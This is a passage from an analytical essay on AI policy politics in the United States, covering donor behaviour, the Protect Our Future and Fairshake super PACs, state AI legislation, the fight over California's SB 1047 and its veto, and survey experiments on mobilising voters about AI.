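If this is right, worry about AI does little to drive ordinary party donations. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI has no reason to prefer either one on that issue, however worried she is. Her worry gives her a reason to donate only when two candidates clearly differ on AI, which may happen mainly in primaries if the issue is bipartisan. Hill and Huber didn't test single issues, so this is an extrapolation from their model.

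Donors' own explanations mostly agree with it. About 3,000 people who had given more than $200 to one of the 22 senators seeking re-election in 2012 answered a survey about why they gave.

| Reason for giving | Donors who called it extremely important |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with the candidate on the issues | 71% |
| Affecting the result of the election | 56% |
| Finding the opponent unacceptable | 52% |
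| Expecting the candidate to help business | 33% |
| Effects on the donor's own work | 19% |
| A colleague or a political group asked | 4% each |

The figures for self-interest may be too low, because people may prefer to present themselves as principled. Donation records still support the general picture. When a challenger won a seat and then ran again as the incumbent, contributions from business PACs rose by about 150 per cent and those from unions and ideological groups by about 50 per cent, but contributions from individuals didn't change. Business PACs seem to donate to build a working relationship with whoever holds the seat, while individuals seem to donate to candidates they agree with.

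### Giving after heat waves and shootings

Surveys like these show who gives, but not whether rising concern leads to new donations. Weather allows a cleaner test because campaigns can't control it. *Extreme Weather and the Politics of Climate Change* (Liao and Ruiz Junco, 2019) examined donations to Democrats through the platform ActBlue between 2006 and 2012. It compared each county's weekly temperature with the county's average for that month over the previous 30 years, controlling for national events and ActBlue's growth.

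A week that was 1°F warmer than normal brought 1.2 per cent more contributions in the same week. Over that week and the following four, the extra contributions added up to 2.7 per cent of a normal week's total. The effect shrank to less than half its initial size by the fourth following week. It was stronger where the local member of Congress had a poor record on environmental votes, as Hill and Huber's account of stakes would predict. The average gift stayed at about $13, so the increase came from more gifts.

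The effect was tiny in dollars. The average county sent about $150 a week through ActBlue. If the effect grows in proportion to temperature, a week 10°F hotter than normal would have brought in about $40 more over five weeks. At the time, ActBlue handled less than 1 per cent of the money given to Democrats, so the full response may have been larger, though no realistic heat wave would have raised enough to fund a campaign.

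Disasters seem to matter more over a whole election cycle. Liao and Ruiz Junco also studied House races from 1990 to 2012 in districts hit by storms, fires and other climate-related disasters. Where the incumbent had voted against environmental bills, both candidates raised more money, with most of the increase going to the challenger. A challenger was also more likely to run. The incumbent became somewhat less likely to win, which Liao and Ruiz Junco call a "moderate electoral penalty" in the published article. Earthquakes and tornadoes, which people don't usually blame on climate change, had no such effect.

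In *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, the political scientist Matt Grossmann reports findings that temperature shocks and disasters have small, inconsistent effects on opinion and do not seem to lead to climate reforms at any level of government.

Mass shootings are a harder test because they are much more shocking than a warm week. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) examines 44 shootings between 2011 and 2021. It uses regression discontinuity in time, which fits one trend line to the days before an event and another to the days after, and treats the jump between the lines as the event's effect. The method works here because the public can't predict when a shooting will happen.

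The ten shootings with the most news coverage raised Google searches for "gun control" by an average of 2.2 standard deviations. Signatures on gun control petitions also rose sharply, but donations barely did. Reny and colleagues had donation records for one gun control committee, Giffords PAC, and one gun rights committee, the NRA Victory Fund. The amount given to Giffords PAC rose after 5 of 15 shootings, and the amount given to the NRA's committee after only 1. On average, the most publicised shootings brought Giffords PAC more dollars but not more gifts. Reny and colleagues suggest that existing donors gave more and few new people donated. Shootings with little news coverage had no effect on any of the measures.

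This probably understates the response, because undisclosed gifts to the gun groups' 501(c)(4) arms likely make up most of the money that follows a shooting. The study also doesn't report how long any rise in donations lasted. Even so, searching and signing are free, and most people stopped short of donating.

Organised groups behaved differently. *School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue, 2026) uses difference-in-differences to compare House districts that had a fatal school shooting with districts that did not. Spending on candidates in the affected districts rose by 31 per cent among gun rights committees and 20 per cent among gun safety committees. School shootings without deaths had no measurable effect, and neither did mass shootings elsewhere. When the shooting came within two months of an election, spending rose by 2,820 per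 cent among gun rights committees and 917 per cent among gun safety committees.

The direction of these last two figures is more reliable than their size, because a small starting sum can produce a very large percentage increase. *Financial Firepower* (2025), an earlier draft by Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue, put the increase for gun rights committees at 1,730 per cent. The estimates also do not show how long the extra money kept coming, because the draft assumes that each shooting affects its district for 24 months.

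The spending was concentrated in districts decided by five points or less, where the two sides' money offset each other and had no measurable effect on who won. Iwasaki says in Stanford University's *Study examines PAC contributions after school shootings* (2026) that gun safety committees only began to respond as quickly as their opponents after the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida. Gun rights groups had the staff, money and lists to respond within weeks, and the other side needed years to build the same. If a disaster involving AI ever causes similar outrage, the first money will probably come from whichever side already has a committee.

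### What donors get for their money

Donors may want policy in return for their money, but it is hard to show that they get it. Most research has looked at votes in Congress, which mostly don't match donations, according to a brief that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman wrote for the Scholars Strategy Network. Even when they do match, donors may simply have picked politicians who already agreed with them. In *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (AJPS, 2015), Kalla and Broockman write that many people think donations obviously influence politicians, while most political scientists think they obviously don't.

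*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a liberal advocacy group tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its members in each district. All the members who would attend had given to campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Since nothing else differed, any gap in the offices' responses came from describing the visitors as donors.

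The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended in 12.5 per cent of cases when the office knew that the visitors were donors, and in 2.4 per cent when it didn't. When other senior staff are counted too, visitors known to be donors got access three to four times as often. They were ordinary people whom the offices did not know. But the percentages rest on roughly a dozen meetings with a member or chief of staff, all the offices were Democratic, and the experiment measured access, not votes. In *Citizens United*, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that there was "only scant evidence that independent expenditures even ingratiate". The experiment doesn't directly contradict him, because it tested gifts to campaigns, but it makes his view harder to believe.

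Super PACs spend most of their money on voters, where the evidence is less encouraging for donors. Kalla and Broockman's 2018 article *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* pooled 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Each experiment compared the choices of randomly selected voters whom a campaign contacted with those of voters it left alone. The best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Contact months before the vote sometimes persuaded people, but the effect faded by election day. Contact also sometimes worked when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign put great effort into finding voters who might care.

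In primaries and ballot measures, campaigns did persuade people. This fits the earlier point that safe seats are cheap to influence, since primary voters can't choose by party. However, most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits, and very few tested television, where super PACs spend most of their money. The finding gives good reason to doubt claims that a committee "bought" a general election, but doesn't rule them out.

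### Protect Our Future and the Oregon primary

Two super PACs tried large-scale spending in primaries before AI companies did. Protect Our Future launched in early 2022 to support Democratic candidates who would take pandemic prevention seriously. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supplied most of its money. He was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and ranks engineered pandemics and advanced AI among the greatest dangers. The PAC spent about $24 million in that year's Democratic primaries.

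Protect Our Future spent the most on Carrick Flynn, a researcher on AI policy and pandemic preparedness who had never held office. He ran in Oregon's new 6th congressional district, around Salem and the south-western suburbs of Portland. The group's spending on him exceeded $10 million, an unusually large sum for a House primary. House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to the Democratic leadership, added about $1 million. That angered Hispanic members of Congress, because one of Flynn's rivals was Andrea Salinas, a state legislator who, if elected, would be among the first Hispanic people to represent Oregon in Congress.

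The advertisements mostly presented Flynn as a local man from a poor family and contained little about pandemics. His rivals jointly attacked the spending, which became one of the main subjects of the campaign. In May 2022 Salinas won with about 37 per cent of the vote. Flynn came second with about 18 per cent, or roughly 13,000 votes, so the committee had spent more than $700 per vote.

This race is weak evidence for the lesson usually drawn from it, that money can't buy an election, because nobody knows how Flynn would have done without the money. A little-known first-time candidate might well have finished near the bottom of a crowded field, so the advertising may have worked roughly as the experiments on primaries would predict and still not have been enough. Salinas had a record in the legislature, local endorsements and people willing to knock on doors for her. After the first few million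 dollars, more advertising probably irritated voters and gained Flynn little.

Two years of worry about Covid-19 had not created an issue public for pandemic prevention by the time of the race. The disease had killed about a million Americans by the month of the vote, so most voters had direct experience of a pandemic. Yet the committee did not build its case for Flynn on preventing the next one, and no large group of small donors was funding that cause.

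Protect Our Future did better elsewhere. Most of its candidates won their primaries, including Lucy McBath in Georgia and Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, but many were already strong, so the committee's record overstates its influence. Despite these wins, Congress declined to approve the tens of billions of dollars that advocates wanted for pandemic preparedness.

The committee's greatest weakness was its dependence on one person. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Prosecutors said he had used customers' money for political donations. The committee had no broad base of donors to replace him, and politicians who had welcomed his support hurried to give the money away. An organisation with 10,000 small donors would have been much harder to build, but it could have survived the arrest of any one of them.

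### Fairshake in 2024

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, had a stronger but not much broader donor base. Together with two affiliated committees, one supporting Democrats and the other Republicans, it raised about $200 million for the 2024 elections. Most of the money came from the exchange Coinbase, the payments firm Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network spent roughly $130 million on congressional races.

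There was little public concern behind the campaign spending of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. About 7 per cent of American adults had used or owned cryptocurrency in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve, and few people named the subject as a reason for their vote. Fairshake therefore hardly mentioned crypto in its advertisements. In California's Senate primary, it spent about $10 million on advertisements accusing Katie Porter, a Democratic member of the House and an ally of the industry's critics, of hypocrisy over campaign donations. She finished third. In other races, its advertisements talked about jobs, border security or veterans, depending on what local voters cared about.

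The largest target was Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat who chaired the Senate banking committee and had resisted laws the industry wanted. Fairshake's network spent over $40 million to defeat him, mostly on ads promoting his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, who won by a little under four points.

It's unclear whether the money decided the result. Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points on the same day, so Brown ran well ahead of his party's presidential candidate and still lost. Fairshake accounted for less than a tenth of the nearly half a billion dollars spent on the race. To change the result, its advertisements would have had to switch about one voter in 55. Television advertising could have an effect that large, but it would be far larger than the effects the field experiments found for other kinds of campaigning in general elections.

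Fairshake also had a reputation for winning because more than 50 of the candidates it backed won. As with Protect Our Future, much of that record came from choosing candidates who were likely to win anyway. It spent about $10 million each on two Democrats in close Senate races, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, and both won. Supporting both parties protected the industry whichever one controlled Congress, much as business PACs protect their interests by giving to incumbents.

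Fairshake's influence probably came less from changing votes than from warning other politicians, and Molly White thought the AI committees had the same aim. A politician who opposed the crypto industry could face $40 million in hostile spending, while one who supported it risked almost nothing because so few voters cared about the issue. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value is tied to the dollar. Eighteen Democratic senators had voted for it. Republicans controlled both chambers by then and Trump had become an enthusiastic supporter of the industry, so the law might have passed without Fairshake, though perhaps with fewer Democratic votes.

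Fairshake announced soon after the 2024 election that it already had more than $100 million for 2026. Its donors expected to keep profiting from the laws they were spending money to pass, whereas Bankman-Fried's pandemic committee could not offer donors a profit. Andreessen Horowitz was also a large investor in AI. Starting in August 2025, donors on both sides of the AI debate built networks modeled on Fairshake, with separate committees for each party.

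## 2017 to 2024: bipartisan bills, the extinction statement and the fight over SB 1047

For several years before donors built these networks, AI was a minor subject in American politics, and the parties mostly cooperated on it. House members founded an AI caucus in 2017, and senators founded one in 2019. State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, but few voters noticed. That had changed by the end of 2024, at least in California, where one bill had drawn in film stars, trade unions, venture capitalists and a former Speaker of the House.

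### What legislators thought before ChatGPT

For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and heard back from 129 offices in 44 states. Of those who replied, 65 per cent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 73 per cent agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, while the rest agreed that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. Democrats and Republicans differed by only six points on that question.

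Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans favoured formal regulation, and most other Republicans preferred looser oversight. Fifty-one per cent of Democrats thought the risks of police AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans. The gap was smaller for social media recommendations, where 53 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans thought the risks were greater.

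The response rate was about 2 per cent, and nobody from California or Texas took part. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a gap between the parties must be roughly 17 points to be statistically significant. The survey can therefore detect large disagreements, such as the one over policing, but its findings of agreement are less reliable because it could miss smaller gaps.

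### Five bills and four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues also studied the hearings, speeches and votes behind five bills that became law.

| Law | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that scores defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers get consent before AI reviews a video interview | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers that use AI in hiring report applicants' race | Some Republicans against |
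| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing for discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Republicans split |

They drew four "partisan triggers" from these, choices that can make a new subject partisan. One is how people define the problem. Supporters of the Idaho bill first argued that the software could discriminate by race, which some legislators denied. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, and argued that the public should at least be able to see inside the "black box". The bill then passed with no votes against it.

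Support also depended on the policy tool. In Illinois, both parties supported requiring employers to notify applicants about the use of AI, but a requirement to report race to the state lost some Republican support, even though it carried no penalties. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that much of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans could accept a notice requirement because it implicitly approved the technology, while Democrats could treat it as a first step.

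A third trigger is who testifies. At Colorado's insurance hearings, insurers and chambers of commerce faced twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and the political parties took their usual sides. A year later, six academics supported the limits on facial recognition and only two industry witnesses opposed them. In Idaho, the bill's main backer outside the legislature was a trade group for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release defendants without bail. Testimony from the American Civil Liberties Union, about a lawsuit over an algorithm used in Medicaid decisions, also won over some doubters. Yandle described this kind of pairing between a commercial interest and a moral one.

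The last trigger is the policy field that takes up an issue. A "subsystem" is political scientists' term for such a field and its regular lobbyists, experts and officials. AI had no subsystem, so its advocates could choose one, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". In Colorado, advocates combined policing with schools, which weakened the usual party split over crime. Chaney presented his bill as a technology and government bill rather than a criminal justice one.

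The account is plausible, but five bills can't show which trigger mattered most. Colorado's two bills differed in subject, witnesses, policy tool and opponents at the same time. Every bill in the study became law, so they can't show how often party conflict stops AI bills.

### Votes and local officials

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024), Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues examined 32 roll-call votes on state AI bills between 2019 and 2022. They measured partisanship as the gap between the share of Democrats and the share of Republicans voting yes. AI votes were less partisan than the average vote at the start of the period and more partisan by the end. The gap on AI grew about 8 points a year faster than on other subjects, though that estimate is barely statistically significant.

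The parties divided mainly over bills that protected consumers. With other factors held constant, a Democrat had a 99.8 per cent chance of voting for such a bill and a Republican 84 per cent. On other bills, most of which promoted the industry or studied the technology, party made no clear difference. Even the consumer bills therefore won most Republican votes, although the bills that reach a final vote are usually ones that leaders expect to pass.

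Surveys of local officials seem to show the opposite. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 among Democrats, so the gap between the parties halved.

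Both findings can be true. An official can agree that government should regulate AI without committing to any law, whereas a roll call requires a vote on a particular one. When Hatz and colleagues asked about specific policies, Democrats were again more favourable than Republicans, though officials from both parties expected similar harms. Most of these officials did not expect to make decisions about AI soon, so their answers had no immediate consequences.

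### The pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and 14 became law.

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop on their own, but no major laboratory stopped.

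Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the letter, which had called for a sacrifice from companies, the statement made no specific demands of anyone, which helps to explain why executives signed.

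Nobody can separate the effect of these documents on public opinion from that of ChatGPT, but their effect on legislators is easier to see. The signatories gave respectable backing to an idea that many politicians had thought of as science fiction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis of an AI safety bill, quoted both texts and listed the well-known signatories as evidence that the danger deserved a law.

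New organisations formed to use the attention. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's founders set up a lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. AIPI, the think tank behind several of the polls described earlier, started the same year, as did the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands, organised street protests. Sneha Revanur had already founded the youth group Encode Justice as a teenager in 2020, to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring software, the kind of tool Idaho had regulated. The new lobbying groups had staff and donors but few members, so they needed allies who could bring more people.

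### What SB 1047 required

Their first big attempt to find such allies was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In California, outside groups that promote a bill can be its official sponsors, and SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power.

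The final text, California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of that computing power. The bill was aimed at "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and crimes on a similar scale by an AI system acting with little human oversight. A developer would have had to:

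- protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control
- write a safety plan, publish a version of it and follow it
- test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and not release it if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could sue

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, and proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups.

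Wiener weakened the bill as it moved through the legislature. The first version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, while the final one required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. He also dropped criminal penalties for perjury and a new state division to oversee developers. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) points out that developers already owed the public reasonable care, so the bill mainly spelled out what that duty involved. The bill would also have let the state act against a company that refused to test.

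### The two sides

Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) set out many of the arguments while the bill awaited the governor's decision. The table adds reasons from the sponsors' statements and from press reports.

| Who | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | For | Catastrophic threats may arrive quickly |
| Economic Security California Action | For | Technology companies have too much power |
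| Encode Justice | For | Young people will live with the damage |
| Anthropic | Mildly for, after amendments | Serious misuse may be one to three years away |
| Google, Meta, OpenAI | Against | Government should regulate harmful uses and not development; OpenAI also said national security was a federal matter |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Other states would copy the bill |
| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford computer scientist | Against | It would harm open models and university research |
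| Representative Zoe Lofgren, Democrat | Against | It put hypothetical harms ahead of present ones |

Li's objection explains why investors in small companies fought a bill that covered only very expensive models. Many start-ups build on "open" models, which companies such as Meta let anyone download and modify. If Meta could be liable for what others did with its models, it might stop releasing them. Wiener responded with amendments that limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and passed responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training. Bengio, who supported the bill, replied to Li that a dangerous open model could do irreversible harm because its developer can't recall it.

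Lofgren's objection echoed the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Wiener answered that other bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination. One of them, an AI discrimination bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, died the same week SB 1047 passed. She withdrew it because the Senate had cut it back so severely. Her bill would have affected many employers and other businesses that use AI, while SB 1047 affected a handful of developers, so SB 1047 may have had fewer natural opponents, though more famous ones.

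Amendments did not win over the California Chamber of Commerce. In the spring it had pointed out a real flaw in the bill. Developers could escape most of its duties by certifying that a model was not dangerous, but they had to do so before training it, when there was nothing to test. The Assembly committee agreed and removed the exemption. In August, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) still told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill, and called for a national approach. Anthropic, which had also asked for changes and received some of them, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs.

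The argument for federal rules was hard to test because Congress was not close to passing any. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* challenged OpenAI to say whether it would support an identical federal law. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his.

Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reports that more than 150 organisations and people registered objections to SB 1047, over three times as many as registered support. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told the outlet that venture capital firms had activated a network of AI companies. This is what Olson would predict. The supporters widened the dispute, as Schattschneider would have advised. According to the sponsors, over 4,000 people called the governor's office in September, and more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, backed the bill.

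### The votes and the veto

The Senate had approved an early version in May by 32 votes to 1, before most of the opposition organised. In August the Assembly passed the final bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of the bill's Wikipedia article. More senators voted against it even though the bill had become milder, which suggests that the summer's lobbying had some effect. Party did not decide the outcome. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the Assembly's yes votes. The most prominent politicians against the bill were Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor. The partisan triggers can't explain a fight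 that divided a single party.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a rule based on a model's size could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

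The first criticism has some merit. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million floor would have changed only with inflation, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. Without that floor, though, the bill would have covered the start-ups that opponents said they wanted to protect. Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

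It is unclear whether lobbying caused the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed a "deep pocketed tech industry". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, had predicted the veto because Newsom regarded technology as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy. If he was right, Newsom would not have needed much lobbying. Supporters had no realistic chance of overriding the veto, which takes two-thirds of each house. The bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of that, and the legislature had not overridden a governor for more than four decades.

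### Shared beliefs or a shared opponent

In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors called their side a "broad bipartisan coalition" and said it included the Service Employees International Union, the Iron Workers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, ParentsTogether, more than 70 academics and over 120 employees of leading AI companies.

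Some of the evidence suggests that the bill's supporters shared an opponent. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), a release from Economic Security California Action, presented the bill as a way to hold "Big Tech" accountable, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund talked about catastrophe. Unions had their own disputes with technology companies over automation and monitoring, but the sponsors' list doesn't include their reasons for supporting the bill. Musk's endorsement was lukewarm. He had warned about AI for years, but he also owned a rival AI company and was suing OpenAI.

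A common enemy can't explain everyone's position, though. Anthropic would have had to obey the bill, and so would Musk's company once its models were large enough. Newsom had just signed two bills that actors wanted, which restricted digital copies of performers. If the actors had cared only about their own jobs, they could have stopped there. Instead, a group of celebrities, many of them SAG-AFTRA members, thanked him and urged him to sign SB 1047 as well, in a letter quoted by The Verge Today that said the bill was "not about protecting artists".

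Shared belief in the danger did not hold people together either. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement, yet OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic gave it only cautious support. In Weible and Nohrstedt's terms, the bill's supporters may have shared only an opinion about one measure. That is a fairly weak bond, and in their framework deeper shared beliefs would normally come first.

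In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill on the same subject as SB 1047. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, sponsored the new bill too, and the Secure AI Project joined them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded support from civil society, labour, AI safety groups and Anthropic. The alliance had therefore lasted beyond one bill, but it had not yet had to agree on a different subject or turn down a deal that favoured only some of its members.

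### Which state AI bills pass

A 2026 conference paper used logistic regression to estimate how the features of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2024 affected their odds of passing. Bills with larger coalitions behind them had much better odds, as did bills whose sponsors were aligned with the state's executive. The sponsor's party made little difference by itself.

The coalition result is encouraging for organisers, but the causation may partly go the other way. People like to join a bill that already looks likely to pass, and sponsors often attract them by removing whatever was controversial. A large coalition may therefore be a sign that a bill is easy to pass. SB 1047 had many allies and a Democratic sponsor under a Democratic governor, and still failed.

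Party seems to matter more at other stages, such as introduction. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, compared how states introduce AI bills, using 385 bills tracked for the 2025 sessions. Every state had at least one. The states with the most bills either leaned Democratic and had younger populations, or were rich and had Democratic governors. If Democrats introduce more bills but a sponsor's party hardly affects a bill's chances, the likely reason is that in most states one party controls the legislature and passes its own members' bills, whichever party that is.

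Parinandi and colleagues had looked at earlier adoption, when only 27 of 181 bills became law. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws, though the estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Jacobson and colleagues cite the same study as showing no effect of one-party control. Parinandi and colleagues also found that states adopted fewer AI laws when unemployment and inflation were high, and suggest that legislators feared looking indifferent to jobs. That explanation is shaky because unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted legislative sessions, and their inflation figure is national, with only one value a year for all fifty states.

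The finding that the executive is important fits California best. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts co-led by Li how the state should govern the most advanced models. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but left out SB 1047's outside audits and shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

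## Survey experiments on whether AI can mobilise voters

Polls on SB 1047 found that most Californians favoured the bill once a pollster had described it, but agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. A campaign needs people to sign petitions, donate or change their vote. From late 2024, several teams of researchers tested whether messages about AI could persuade people to do these things. Most of the messages changed people's stated opinions, but those opinions were a poor guide to what people would do.

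### A politician's speech and a petition

The largest of these tests, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 adults (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy) between 10 October and 4 November 2024, just before the American presidential election. It first asked people what they knew and expected of AI and industrial robots. A control group of 3,304 then went straight on to the next questions, while the rest each read one of three short speeches by an invented politician with no party.

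The optimistic speech promised higher productivity and new jobs, and pledged not to let "misplaced fears" stop technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, with the gains going to "tech tycoons", and pledged to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and pledged to do both. Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing.

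All participants then said whether policymakers should intervene on AI and automation, and which policies they favoured. Finally, they could choose one of three real Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three speeches, and say they would sign it.

The control group was already worried about AI. Sixty-six per cent expected it to reduce the number of jobs, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 per cent said they would sign a petition. The table shows the effect of each speech relative to the control group, in percentage points. Brackets mark estimates that could easily be due to chance.

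| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Would sign any petition | Would sign the optimistic one | Would sign the balanced one | Would sign the pessimistic one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | (−1.3) | (+0.6) | −2.3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −3.4 | (+1.3) | (−1.4) |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | (+0.8) | (−0.9) | (+0.8) | (+0.9) |

The pessimistic speech made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their views on intervention. It did not make them noticeably more willing to sign any petition, including the one that repeated the speech's argument. The other two speeches made people less willing to sign.

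The paper's subtitle says that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential", which slightly overstates this evidence. The optimistic and balanced speeches reduced it, but the pessimistic speech, the one a campaign against AI companies would use, did not. The results suggest that reassurance makes people less willing to act, and that alarm adds little when most people are already alarmed. Among the Americans, the optimistic speech cut willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 5.2 points and the balanced speech cut it by 4.4. In Germany and Italy, neither speech clearly reduced support for that petition, although Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries overall.

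The pessimistic speech did move one group, people over 65, though the averages don't show it. It raised their willingness to sign a petition by 6.7 points and their support for the pessimistic petition by 7.7. The effects were smaller, at about 5 points each, among people who were neither working nor studying, a group that includes many of the same pensioners. Battiston and colleagues compared about a dozen subgroups, so some were bound to stand out by chance, but 7.7 points is about four times its standard error. Older Americans vote more reliably than younger ones, so this could matter to a campaign. The result is surprising because retired people have no jobs to lose to AI. One explanation is that people respond more to what they think AI will do to the country than to what they think it will do to them. None of the speeches significantly changed how likely people thought they were to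 lose their own jobs.

Some features of the design make the estimates less certain. People with less education more often gave up at the comprehension questions. The control group never saw these questions, so the groups that read a speech were slightly better educated than it was. Reweighting the answers to correct for this did not change the results. When the researchers dropped people who repeatedly answered the questions wrong, the optimistic and balanced speeches cut willingness to sign by more than 6 points. But that test compares careful readers with a control group that still includes careless ones, so the smaller estimates are more reliable.

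### Why parties left the subject alone

Battiston and colleagues wanted to explain why parties that compete on so many issues had said so little about AI. They sorted party leaders' Facebook posts since 2020 and the parties' latest election programmes by subject, and found little about AI or automation in any of the three countries.

Part of their explanation is that the subject does not divide people in a way that helps politicians. Politicians usually look for issues that make their own side angrier, but these speeches mostly moved people who started on the other side. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised worries about jobs mainly among optimists. Optimists who changed their minds tended to choose the balanced petition or none at all.

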